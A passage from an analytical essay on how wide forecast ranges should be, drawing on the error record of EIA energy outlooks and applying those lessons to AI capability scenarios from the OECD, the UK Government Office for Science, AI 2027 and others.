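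Kaack and colleagues give a standard deviation of 10.8% for total energy use twelve years ahead. Applied to the 2026 outlook, this produces an 80% interval for 2037 from 12% below the baseline to 16% above it, a width of 28 percentage points. EIA's eleven cases for 2050, twice as far ahead, span only about 19 points.

### Extreme errors

The factors of seven and nine are based on normally distributed errors, but Shlyakhter and colleagues found that energy projections miss by very large amounts more often than a normal distribution implies.

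In *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors*, Shlyakhter compared projections for 1990 from EIA's 1983, 1985 and 1987 outlooks with actual outcomes, using 177 to 185 sectors from each edition. He treated the distance between the low and high cases as a 68% range, so half that distance equaled one standard deviation. He then calculated how many standard deviations each outcome was from the reference case.

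The errors fell about equally on both sides, so a shared bias can't explain them. Projections for large, aggregated sectors were no more reliable than those for small ones.

The explanation in Shlyakhter and Kammen, in *Uncertainties in Modeling Low Probability/High Consequence Events*, is that forecasters misjudge their own uncertainty by different amounts. In some cases the true standard deviation is close to the stated one, and in others it is many times larger. Even if each error is normal, the mixture has far more extreme values than a normal distribution does. For large errors, the chance of missing by more than x stated standard deviations is approximately

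e^(−x / (0.7u + 0.6))

where u measures how badly forecasters understate their uncertainty. For energy projections, u is about 3. The chance of missing by more than five stated standard deviations is then about 16%, compared with less than one in a million under a normal distribution.

Shlyakhter and Kammen suggest multiplying the width of a current range by 4.1 to make it a true 95% range. They also tested this on United Nations population projections. For France in 2005, the UN's low and high projections were 58.0 and 59.7 million, and the widened range was 55.2 to 62.1 million. The population of mainland France was about 61 million, which is above the original range but within the widened one.

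A factor of 4.1 is probably too small for energy. Shlyakhter and Kammen treated the old ranges as 68% ranges but assumed that forecasters had since improved, so they treated current ones as 95% ranges. Without that assumption, the factor doubles to 8.2. The 14% coverage of the 2003 to 2014 editions does not suggest that forecasters improved.

Shlyakhter also left out about a quarter of the energy sectors because their errors were too extreme for the method. A range wide enough to contain every outcome he kept would have covered only 74% of all the sectors.

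The table shows how much extreme errors could matter for EIA's cases. Both columns start from 14% coverage, but the first uses a normal distribution and the second uses a symmetric exponential one, a simplified version of the curve above.

| Desired coverage | Widening factor, normal errors | Widening factor, exponential errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 5 |
| 80% | 7 | 11 |
| 90% | 9 | 15 |
| 95% | 11 | 20 |
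| 99% | 15 | 31 |

The choice of distribution has little effect on a range meant to contain half of all outcomes, but it doubles the factor for a range meant to contain 99%. The choice therefore matters a great deal to a utility that wants to know its worst plausible case.

Shlyakhter's results do not necessarily conflict with Kaack and colleagues' finding that a normal distribution often worked best, because the two studies measured errors differently. Shlyakhter divided each error by the width of the published range, which was much too narrow for some sectors and less so for others. Kaack and colleagues compared each quantity only with its own errors at the same horizon, which removes most of that variation between sectors. Extreme errors are therefore a bigger problem for someone who multiplies a published range by a fixed factor than for someone who uses the standard deviations of past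 errors.

Kaack and colleagues also had at most 31 errors at each horizon, too few to learn much about rare events. With so few, a normal distribution has a practical advantage over a list of past errors, because it allows for errors larger than the worst one so far.

More data can reverse the ranking. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting* (Agovic, 2026) applied the same four methods to EIA's monthly short-term outlook from 2004 to 2024. With over two hundred editions of data, the distributions that followed the observed errors generally did better than the normal distributions, which gave too little probability to sudden price spikes.

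### Too few independent errors

Kaack and colleagues have 31 errors at the shortest horizons and 19 at twelve years. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, found in simulations and exchange-rate data that the method is fairly robust up to ten steps ahead with samples above 120. EIA publishes one edition a year, so its sample would reach 120 shortly after 2100.

The errors also overlap. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.75 that fades steadily as they get further apart, the 31 errors at short horizons give about as precise an estimate of the standard deviation as nine independent errors would, and the 19 at twelve years about as precise an estimate as five. The estimated width would then typically be off by about 24% at short horizons and 31% at twelve years. That uncertainty is still small compared with the change needed, since the range needs to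 be several times as wide.

Newer technologies have even shorter records. EIA's comparison of solar and wind projections in its *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) starts with the 2007 edition, so by 2022 only six editions were old enough to have a ten-year error. Official outlooks have missed by the most on solar power, so planners most need the method there, but it has the least data to work with.

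### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a newer way to build ranges from past errors without assuming a shape for their distribution. In its basic form, a forecaster sorts the n past errors from smallest to largest, ignoring their sign, and extends the range on both sides of the forecast by the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 19 errors, that is the second largest. The range has at least a 90% chance of containing the outcome if the new error is exchangeable with the old ones. *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* (2025) notes that this closely resembles historical simulation, which financial analysts have used since the 1990s.

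The method has worked well for short-term energy forecasts. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) tested it on day-ahead forecasts of electricity load in New York. The errors were strongly correlated over time, so they were not exchangeable, yet 90% ranges contained close to 90% of outcomes for more than twelve years. The study used only data from 2005 on, because the typical error had shifted by about 2.5 percentage points that January. Researchers with daily data can discard everything before such a break and still have enough left, but EIA would lose most of its record.

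No published study seems to have applied conformal prediction to long-range energy outlooks. Software would not be an obstacle, because *conformalForecast* (2026) describes a free package that accepts forecasts from any source and keeps the errors for each horizon separate. Its example is also short-term, using electricity prices in five Australian regions. The harder problem is that the method can't make up for having only 19 overlapping errors, or for a change in the energy system that makes old errors a poor guide to new ones.

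### Changing models and structural breaks

Lee and Scholtes prove that, with enough data, intervals based on past errors have the right coverage even if the forecasting model is wrong. The proof assumes that the process generating the data is stationary, meaning its statistical behavior doesn't change over time, and that the forecaster keeps using the same method.

Neither condition holds for the Annual Energy Outlook. EIA writes that its model "is not static, and statistical biases may change over time". Between its 2018 and 2022 reviews, the average error rose from 19.6% to 36.0% for coal consumption and from 14.3% to 19.4% for crude oil production. Longer horizons account for some of the increase, but a planner who set a range from the 2018 figures would still have had reason to widen it in 2022.

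Kaack and colleagues tried two schemes that gave more weight to the most relevant errors. In one, they looked for breaks in the record and weighted the periods between them differently. The schemes improved on Williams and Goodman's original method only in some cases.

A structural break can also make forecasts err in the opposite direction from past ones. In 1972, a forecaster could have checked the 1963 study by Resources for the Future against energy use in 1970 and found its path about 13% too low. That error would have suggested that Dupree and West's new projection of 201 EJ for 2000 might also be too low, but it was almost twice the actual figure.

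Coal shows that a range based on past errors can be too narrow even when those errors include part of the break. EIA's 2006 outlook overestimated coal production in 2012 by 25%. Kaack and colleagues' standard deviation for that horizon is 10.2%, so the miss was about 2.5 standard deviations. A normal distribution would produce a miss at least that large only about 1.4% of the time. The standard deviation includes errors from the shale years, but a planner in 2006 would have had only the earlier, smaller errors.

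Kaack and colleagues recommend publishing error-based ranges together with scenarios. The ranges would show how far projections usually miss, and the scenarios could cover abrupt changes that aren't in the past record. For EIA in 2005, that would have meant adding a case with much cheaper shale gas.

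## How wide sets of AI scenarios should be

EIA can use more than thirty years of its own errors to set the width of a range. People who write AI scenarios have almost no past errors to use, because most of their target years are still ahead. The energy record can help them, but only some of its lessons apply to AI, which changes faster than any energy system.

### Four published sets

The OECD published the set of scenarios that is easiest to put into numbers. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios for mid-2030, using evidence up to October 2025. They range from AI systems staying about as capable as they were in 2025 to systems matching or surpassing people at most or all cognitive tasks. The paper presents all four as plausible and gives no probabilities.

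One measure Hobbs and colleagues use is the length of software task that the best AI model completes half the time. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time, and reports the time at which the chance is 50%. Hobbs and colleagues start from about 2.3 hours in 2025 and vary how quickly that figure doubles.

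| Scenario | Assumption | Task length in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | A doubling every 7 months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | Over 1 month |

These are 24-hour days, since the paper's month is 43,830 minutes. A "2-day" task would take a person six eight-hour working days, and a "24-day" task about 14 working weeks.

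*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, has five scenarios built on six uncertainties, including capability, adoption and cooperation between countries. By 2030, AI in these scenarios ranges from outperforming humans at a minority of cognitive tasks to outperforming experts at virtually all of them. The project's scope excluded estimating how likely each scenario is. The scenarios also leave out any new British government policy so that officials can use them to test policies.

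The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows one path, with two endings, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says the timing was close to the lead author's median forecast when they began writing. *AI 2027* therefore resembles a reference case without side cases. Lifland adds that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but gives readers something specific to examine.

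Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) treats AI as one influence on energy. In Surge, an AI boom speeds up growth and the private sector deploys carbon capture faster. In Archipelagos, countries focus on their own security and the economy grows more slowly. A third scenario, Horizon, works backward from limiting warming to 1.5°C. Shell writes that Surge and Archipelagos explore "a plausible range", which covers energy and emissions to 2100. The scenarios include one fast case for AI itself but state no limits on how slowly or quickly it might improve.

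### The record so far

Nobody can yet calculate coverage for these sets, but AI capabilities have already passed the bottom of the OECD's range. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the best model could complete five-hour tasks in January 2026, a month before the OECD paper appeared. That is above the Progress Stalls figure for 2030. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing METR's latest update, reports that by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is about 40 hours, close to the 48 hours that Progress Slows reaches in mid-2030.

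Faisal also reports that task length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, task length will pass the Progress Continues figure around January 2028. The 2030 outcome will still fall inside the OECD's range, but this will be weak evidence of foresight because "over 1 month" has no upper limit.

Cotra, who now works at METR, published a range that people can check against the outcome. In January 2026 she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best model's task length at the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40, which put a 60% probability on the range between them. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, and in March she raised her guess to over 100. Growth at the November rate would give about 50 hours at the end of December, a little above her January range and half her March figure, so her first forecast seems to have been too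 low and her second too high.

Large measurement error makes this result less certain. The 95% interval for February's 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time, though it has since added longer ones.

In a larger test, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 survey respondents with the results. Most respondents with AI experience had worked in the field for five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

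| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixes to real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
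| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters predicted test scores well but made their largest errors on AI's effects on the world. Revenue was almost twice the forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its forecast. OpenAI raised its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse to "high", which the median forecaster had given only a 30% chance. The comparison uses medians, so it measures how accurate the central forecasts were, not whether each person's range was wide enough.

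The AI Futures Project has graded its own work twice. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The best SWE-bench score in mid-2025 was 74.5% instead of the predicted 85%, but OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Aggregating by category put the overall pace at 58% to 66%, while aggregating over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders preferred the lower figures because nearly half of the individual predictions were about computing power.

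In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, since the update dropped the mid-2025 test scores, where the scenario had been too optimistic. The update also reports that China had not yet consolidated its AI projects, which the scenario had described for mid-2026, and that the project's biggest error was overestimating how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

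The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for full automation of coding from the scenario's 2027 to late 2029, then earlier again, to mid-2028, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Revisions of one to two years within about a year suggest that any range for this date should span several years.

The State of AI Report, a yearly review that ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, has the longest record. It graded its own 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, marking 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The 48% success rate is hard to interpret because the report gave no probabilities, and the same rate would be excellent for unlikely events but poor for near certainties.

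### What carries over from energy

AI scenario writers face several of the problems that made energy ranges too narrow. The survey forecasters started from a revenue figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI puts the true total for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling Epoch AI's figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far below the outcome because revenue grew 4.8-fold. The IEA made the same two errors with solar power, using old capacity data and projecting growth that was much too slow.

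The OECD's main scenarios also vary only one thing, the overall speed of AI progress, and assume that the relative rates of progress across abilities stay roughly as they are. The paper adds eight variants, such as AI with poor memory, but most change only a few abilities from one of the main scenarios. The Government Office for Science leaves out new British policy, much as EIA assumes unchanged laws, and in both cases new policy can put the outcome outside the set of scenarios.

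Different groups also share data. The OECD, the Government Office for Science and the AI Futures Project all use METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete as evidence of progress. If those measurements stop reflecting what AI can do in ordinary work, all three will be wrong together, much as EIA's eleven cases would be if S&P Global's economic forecasts were wrong. The problem may be growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

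AI trends also change pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's data, estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The OECD's Progress Continues scenario extends the slower trend, with a doubling every seven months, so AI would go well beyond that scenario if the recent pace continued.

Some AI scenario writers have borrowed directly from energy and climate research. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion, and says it drew on Shell's scenarios and the climate SSPs. The Centre chose its scenarios partly for diversity, which should help, but the methods it borrowed have a mixed record.

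### Why the energy record may mislead

The strongest reason for doubt is feedback, in which AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the size of this effect at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's main finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

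If faster research produces better AI, which in turn speeds up research, growth can exceed any range built from past trends. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Solar power had a milder version of this feedback, because more installations made panels cheaper, but the panels themselves did not speed up research into better ones.

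The OECD's fastest scenario shows how sensitive such a projection is. Suppose that a doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes a fraction *a* less time than the one before. The time needed for any number of doublings can never exceed

7 + 7(1 − a) + 7(1 − a)² + … = 7 / a months

That is 23 months if *a* is 30%, 70 months if it is 10% and 233 months if it is 3%. The formula must fail before task length becomes infinite, but it shows why small changes in *a* matter so much. Hobbs and colleagues call their 10% "relatively arbitrary". They would expect the Progress Accelerates scenario in 2027 at 30%, 2030 at 10%, 2034 at 3% and 2037 with no acceleration.

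Feedback doesn't guarantee an explosion, because shortages of computing power or electricity could slow research, and new ideas could become harder to find. METR can't settle the question publicly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. But this uncertainty raises the top of the range much more than it lowers the bottom, whereas EIA's errors give no such reason for an asymmetric range.

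Forecasters cannot copy Kaack and colleagues' method for AI because they have only a handful of past errors for one-year forecasts and practically none for five-year forecasts. They also lose the quantities they were tracking when models reach the maximum score on a test or a company changes its definitions. In 2025, for example, OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk categories, which left one of the survey's questions without an answer.

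AI scenarios also go out of date faster than energy scenarios. An energy outlook is still usable after two years, but by then an AI scenario may describe developments that have already happened. The Government Office for Science wrote its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 and published it in 2025. It reports that the length of software tasks AI could complete rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase.

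A different objection is that AI forecasts are already wide enough. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for human-level AI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. The OECD's scenarios range from no progress to superhuman AI. If energy forecasters erred mainly by making their ranges too narrow, AI forecasters as a group may not be making the same mistake.

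However, disagreement between forecasters doesn't show how unsure each of them is, as the forecasts of American energy use for 2000 also showed. A planner who trusts one forecaster gets only that person's range. Some forecasters do allow for overconfidence in their own models. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one author judged his model's probabilities of automated coding too high and lowered them from 70% to 60% for January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% for January 2035. Ranges can also be wide for dates but narrow for other quantities, such as next year's revenue.

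The causes of narrow ranges therefore apply to AI scenarios too. EIA's cases needed to be about seven times as wide to contain 80% of outcomes, but that factor does not apply to AI, and nobody has the data to calculate an equivalent for AI scenarios.

### An example with computing capacity

Suppose a scenario set has AI computing capacity growing two- to threefold a year. After four years, capacity is between 2⁴ = 16 and 3⁴ = 81 times its starting level. The scenario developers then decide to make the range three times as wide.

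Tripling the ordinary width of the range from 16 to 81 would produce negative capacity, which is impossible. The range extends 32.5 on either side of its midpoint, 48.5, so the new range would run from −49 to 146. Capacity grows multiplicatively, so the range should be widened on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios.

1. Find the geometric midpoint: √(16 × 81) = 36.
2. Find the ratio from the midpoint to either end: 81 / 36 = 2.25, and 36 / 16 = 2.25.
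3. Triple the logarithmic distance, which means cubing the ratio: 2.25³ ≈ 11.4.
4. Divide and multiply: 36 / 11.4 ≈ 3, and 36 × 11.4 ≈ 410.

The new range of about 3 to 410 times corresponds to yearly growth of between 1.33-fold and 4.5-fold.

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that newly sold AI computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The recent rate is well inside both ranges and would multiply newly sold capacity by 39 over four years. Growth at the 2023 rate would multiply it by almost 1,300 over the same period, which is outside both ranges.

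| Growth over four years | Total | 16 to 81 | 3 to 410 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold every year | 39 | Inside | Inside |
| Sixfold once, then 2.5-fold for three years | 94 | Above | Inside |
| Sixfold for two years, then 2.5-fold for two | 225 | Above | Inside |
| Sixfold every year | 1,296 | Above | Above |
| 2.5-fold once, then no growth | 2.5 | Below | Below |

The second row is roughly what happened from 2023 to 2026. A narrow range chosen at the start of 2023 would have missed this outcome by a little, while the wide range would have included it. One outcome isn't enough to show that three is the right factor. A factor of seven, taken from EIA's record, would give a range from an 88% fall to a 10,500-fold increase, which would include almost any outcome.

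Authors should also say whether "twofold to threefold" describes each year or the average over all four years. The range of 16 to 81 comes from holding growth at one extreme throughout. If each year's growth were independent of the others, fast and slow years would partly cancel, and a range with the same coverage would run only from 24 to 54.

### Five rules and how they hold up

Authors should **state how often they expect outcomes to fall inside their ranges**. Cotra gave percentiles, so outcomes can count for or against her range. The OECD did not, so an evaluator can only compare its range with the 60% coverage expected from four random draws. With a stated rate, even ten independent ranges make a useful test. A group that is very unsure can choose a lower rate or a wider range, which would answer a possible objection from Hobbs and colleagues that their experts had little confidence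 in any prediction.

For the 2025 survey, widening both ends of the range works better than raising only the top. A range from a quarter of the median forecast to four times that forecast would have contained both revenue and public concern. Raising only the top, by any amount, would still have missed public concern. The factor of four comes from hindsight, but the forecasts did miss in both directions. Records, such as the longest task any model has completed, are an exception because they can't fall. Their lower limit should be the latest measured value, and the OECD's limit of 4 hours was already below that when the paper appeared.

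At least one scenario should **include a break in the trend**. In January 2026 Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a task length of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster. A separate scenario with a tenfold yearly increase would have started at 5 hours and reached 50, close to where task length now seems likely to end the year. A sudden stop in growth also needs its own scenario, because in the computing example even the tripled range doesn't include the outcome if growth stops after one year.

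The timing of a break matters as well as its size. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau, but none of their four main scenarios follows that path. If task length grew tenfold over the next year and then stopped growing, it would be about 400 hours in 2030. That is between the values in Progress Slows and Progress Continues, but governments would face systems that capable more than two years earlier than either scenario implies.

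Scenarios should also **vary inputs together**. According to figures in the OECD paper, the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year, while better algorithms reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.8 a year between 2012 and 2023. Multiplying the two gives 11.2-fold annual growth in effective computing. Suppose, for illustration, that either rate could be half or double its central value.

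| What the authors vary | Yearly growth in effective computing |
|---|---|
| One input | 5.6 to 22 |
| Both, if independent, with the same coverage as each input's range | 4.2 to 30 |
| Both, if they always move together | 2.8 to 45 |

The truth is probably between the last two rows, because some research suggests that the most important new algorithms bring large gains only in large models. For its 2023 narrative scenarios, the Government Office for Science used a method that covers mixtures a slow-to-fast scale leaves out. It gave five uncertainties two extremes each, which produced 32 combinations. It then removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The vote is a weakness because experts may reject a combination that later happens, as British energy experts did when they rejected burning gas in power stations.

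Finally, authors should **publish quantities that others can check**. People can already learn from the errors in *AI 2027* because it gave dates and figures. They will struggle to decide in 2030 whether AI outperforms humans at "a minority of cognitive tasks". Each important claim also needs more than one measure, because some may fall out of use. Revenue, chip sales and data-center electricity use should stay useful for longer than most tests of AI ability. The conditions attached to a forecast need to be checkable too. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. This is a legitimate choice, but if governments slow AI down, milestones that arrive late will no longer count against the forecast.

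### Whether very wide ranges are useless

Critics may say that if scenario writers follow all five rules, their ranges will be too wide to guide any decision, and planners will go back to a single convenient forecast. A utility can't decide how many power stations to build, for example, if it knows only that computing capacity will grow between 3-fold and 410-fold.

Planners can test a plan against a wide range without choosing a number from it, by asking where in the range the plan fails and whether a cheap change would prevent that. The Government Office for Science reports that British departments have used its first set of scenarios in this way, but its report is not evidence that their decisions improved.

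A narrower range can also lead to a worse decision. Suppose a government could spend $10 million now to prepare for AI that completes month-long tasks, or wait until 2029. Being unprepared when such systems arrive would cost $100 million. A range of 2029 to 2031 makes waiting look safe. But the OECD's alternative assumptions give dates from 2027 to 2037, so the systems could arrive before 2029, and preparing now is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 10%.

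But the government can't tell from the range alone whether that chance is 2% or 40%. The critics are right that wide ranges without probabilities give a planner little reason to prefer one option to another. Authors could publish two ranges for each quantity, one they expect to contain half of all outcomes and one they expect to contain 90%. A utility could order equipment for the inner range and secure land and grid connections for the outer one, then build on that land only if demand grows.
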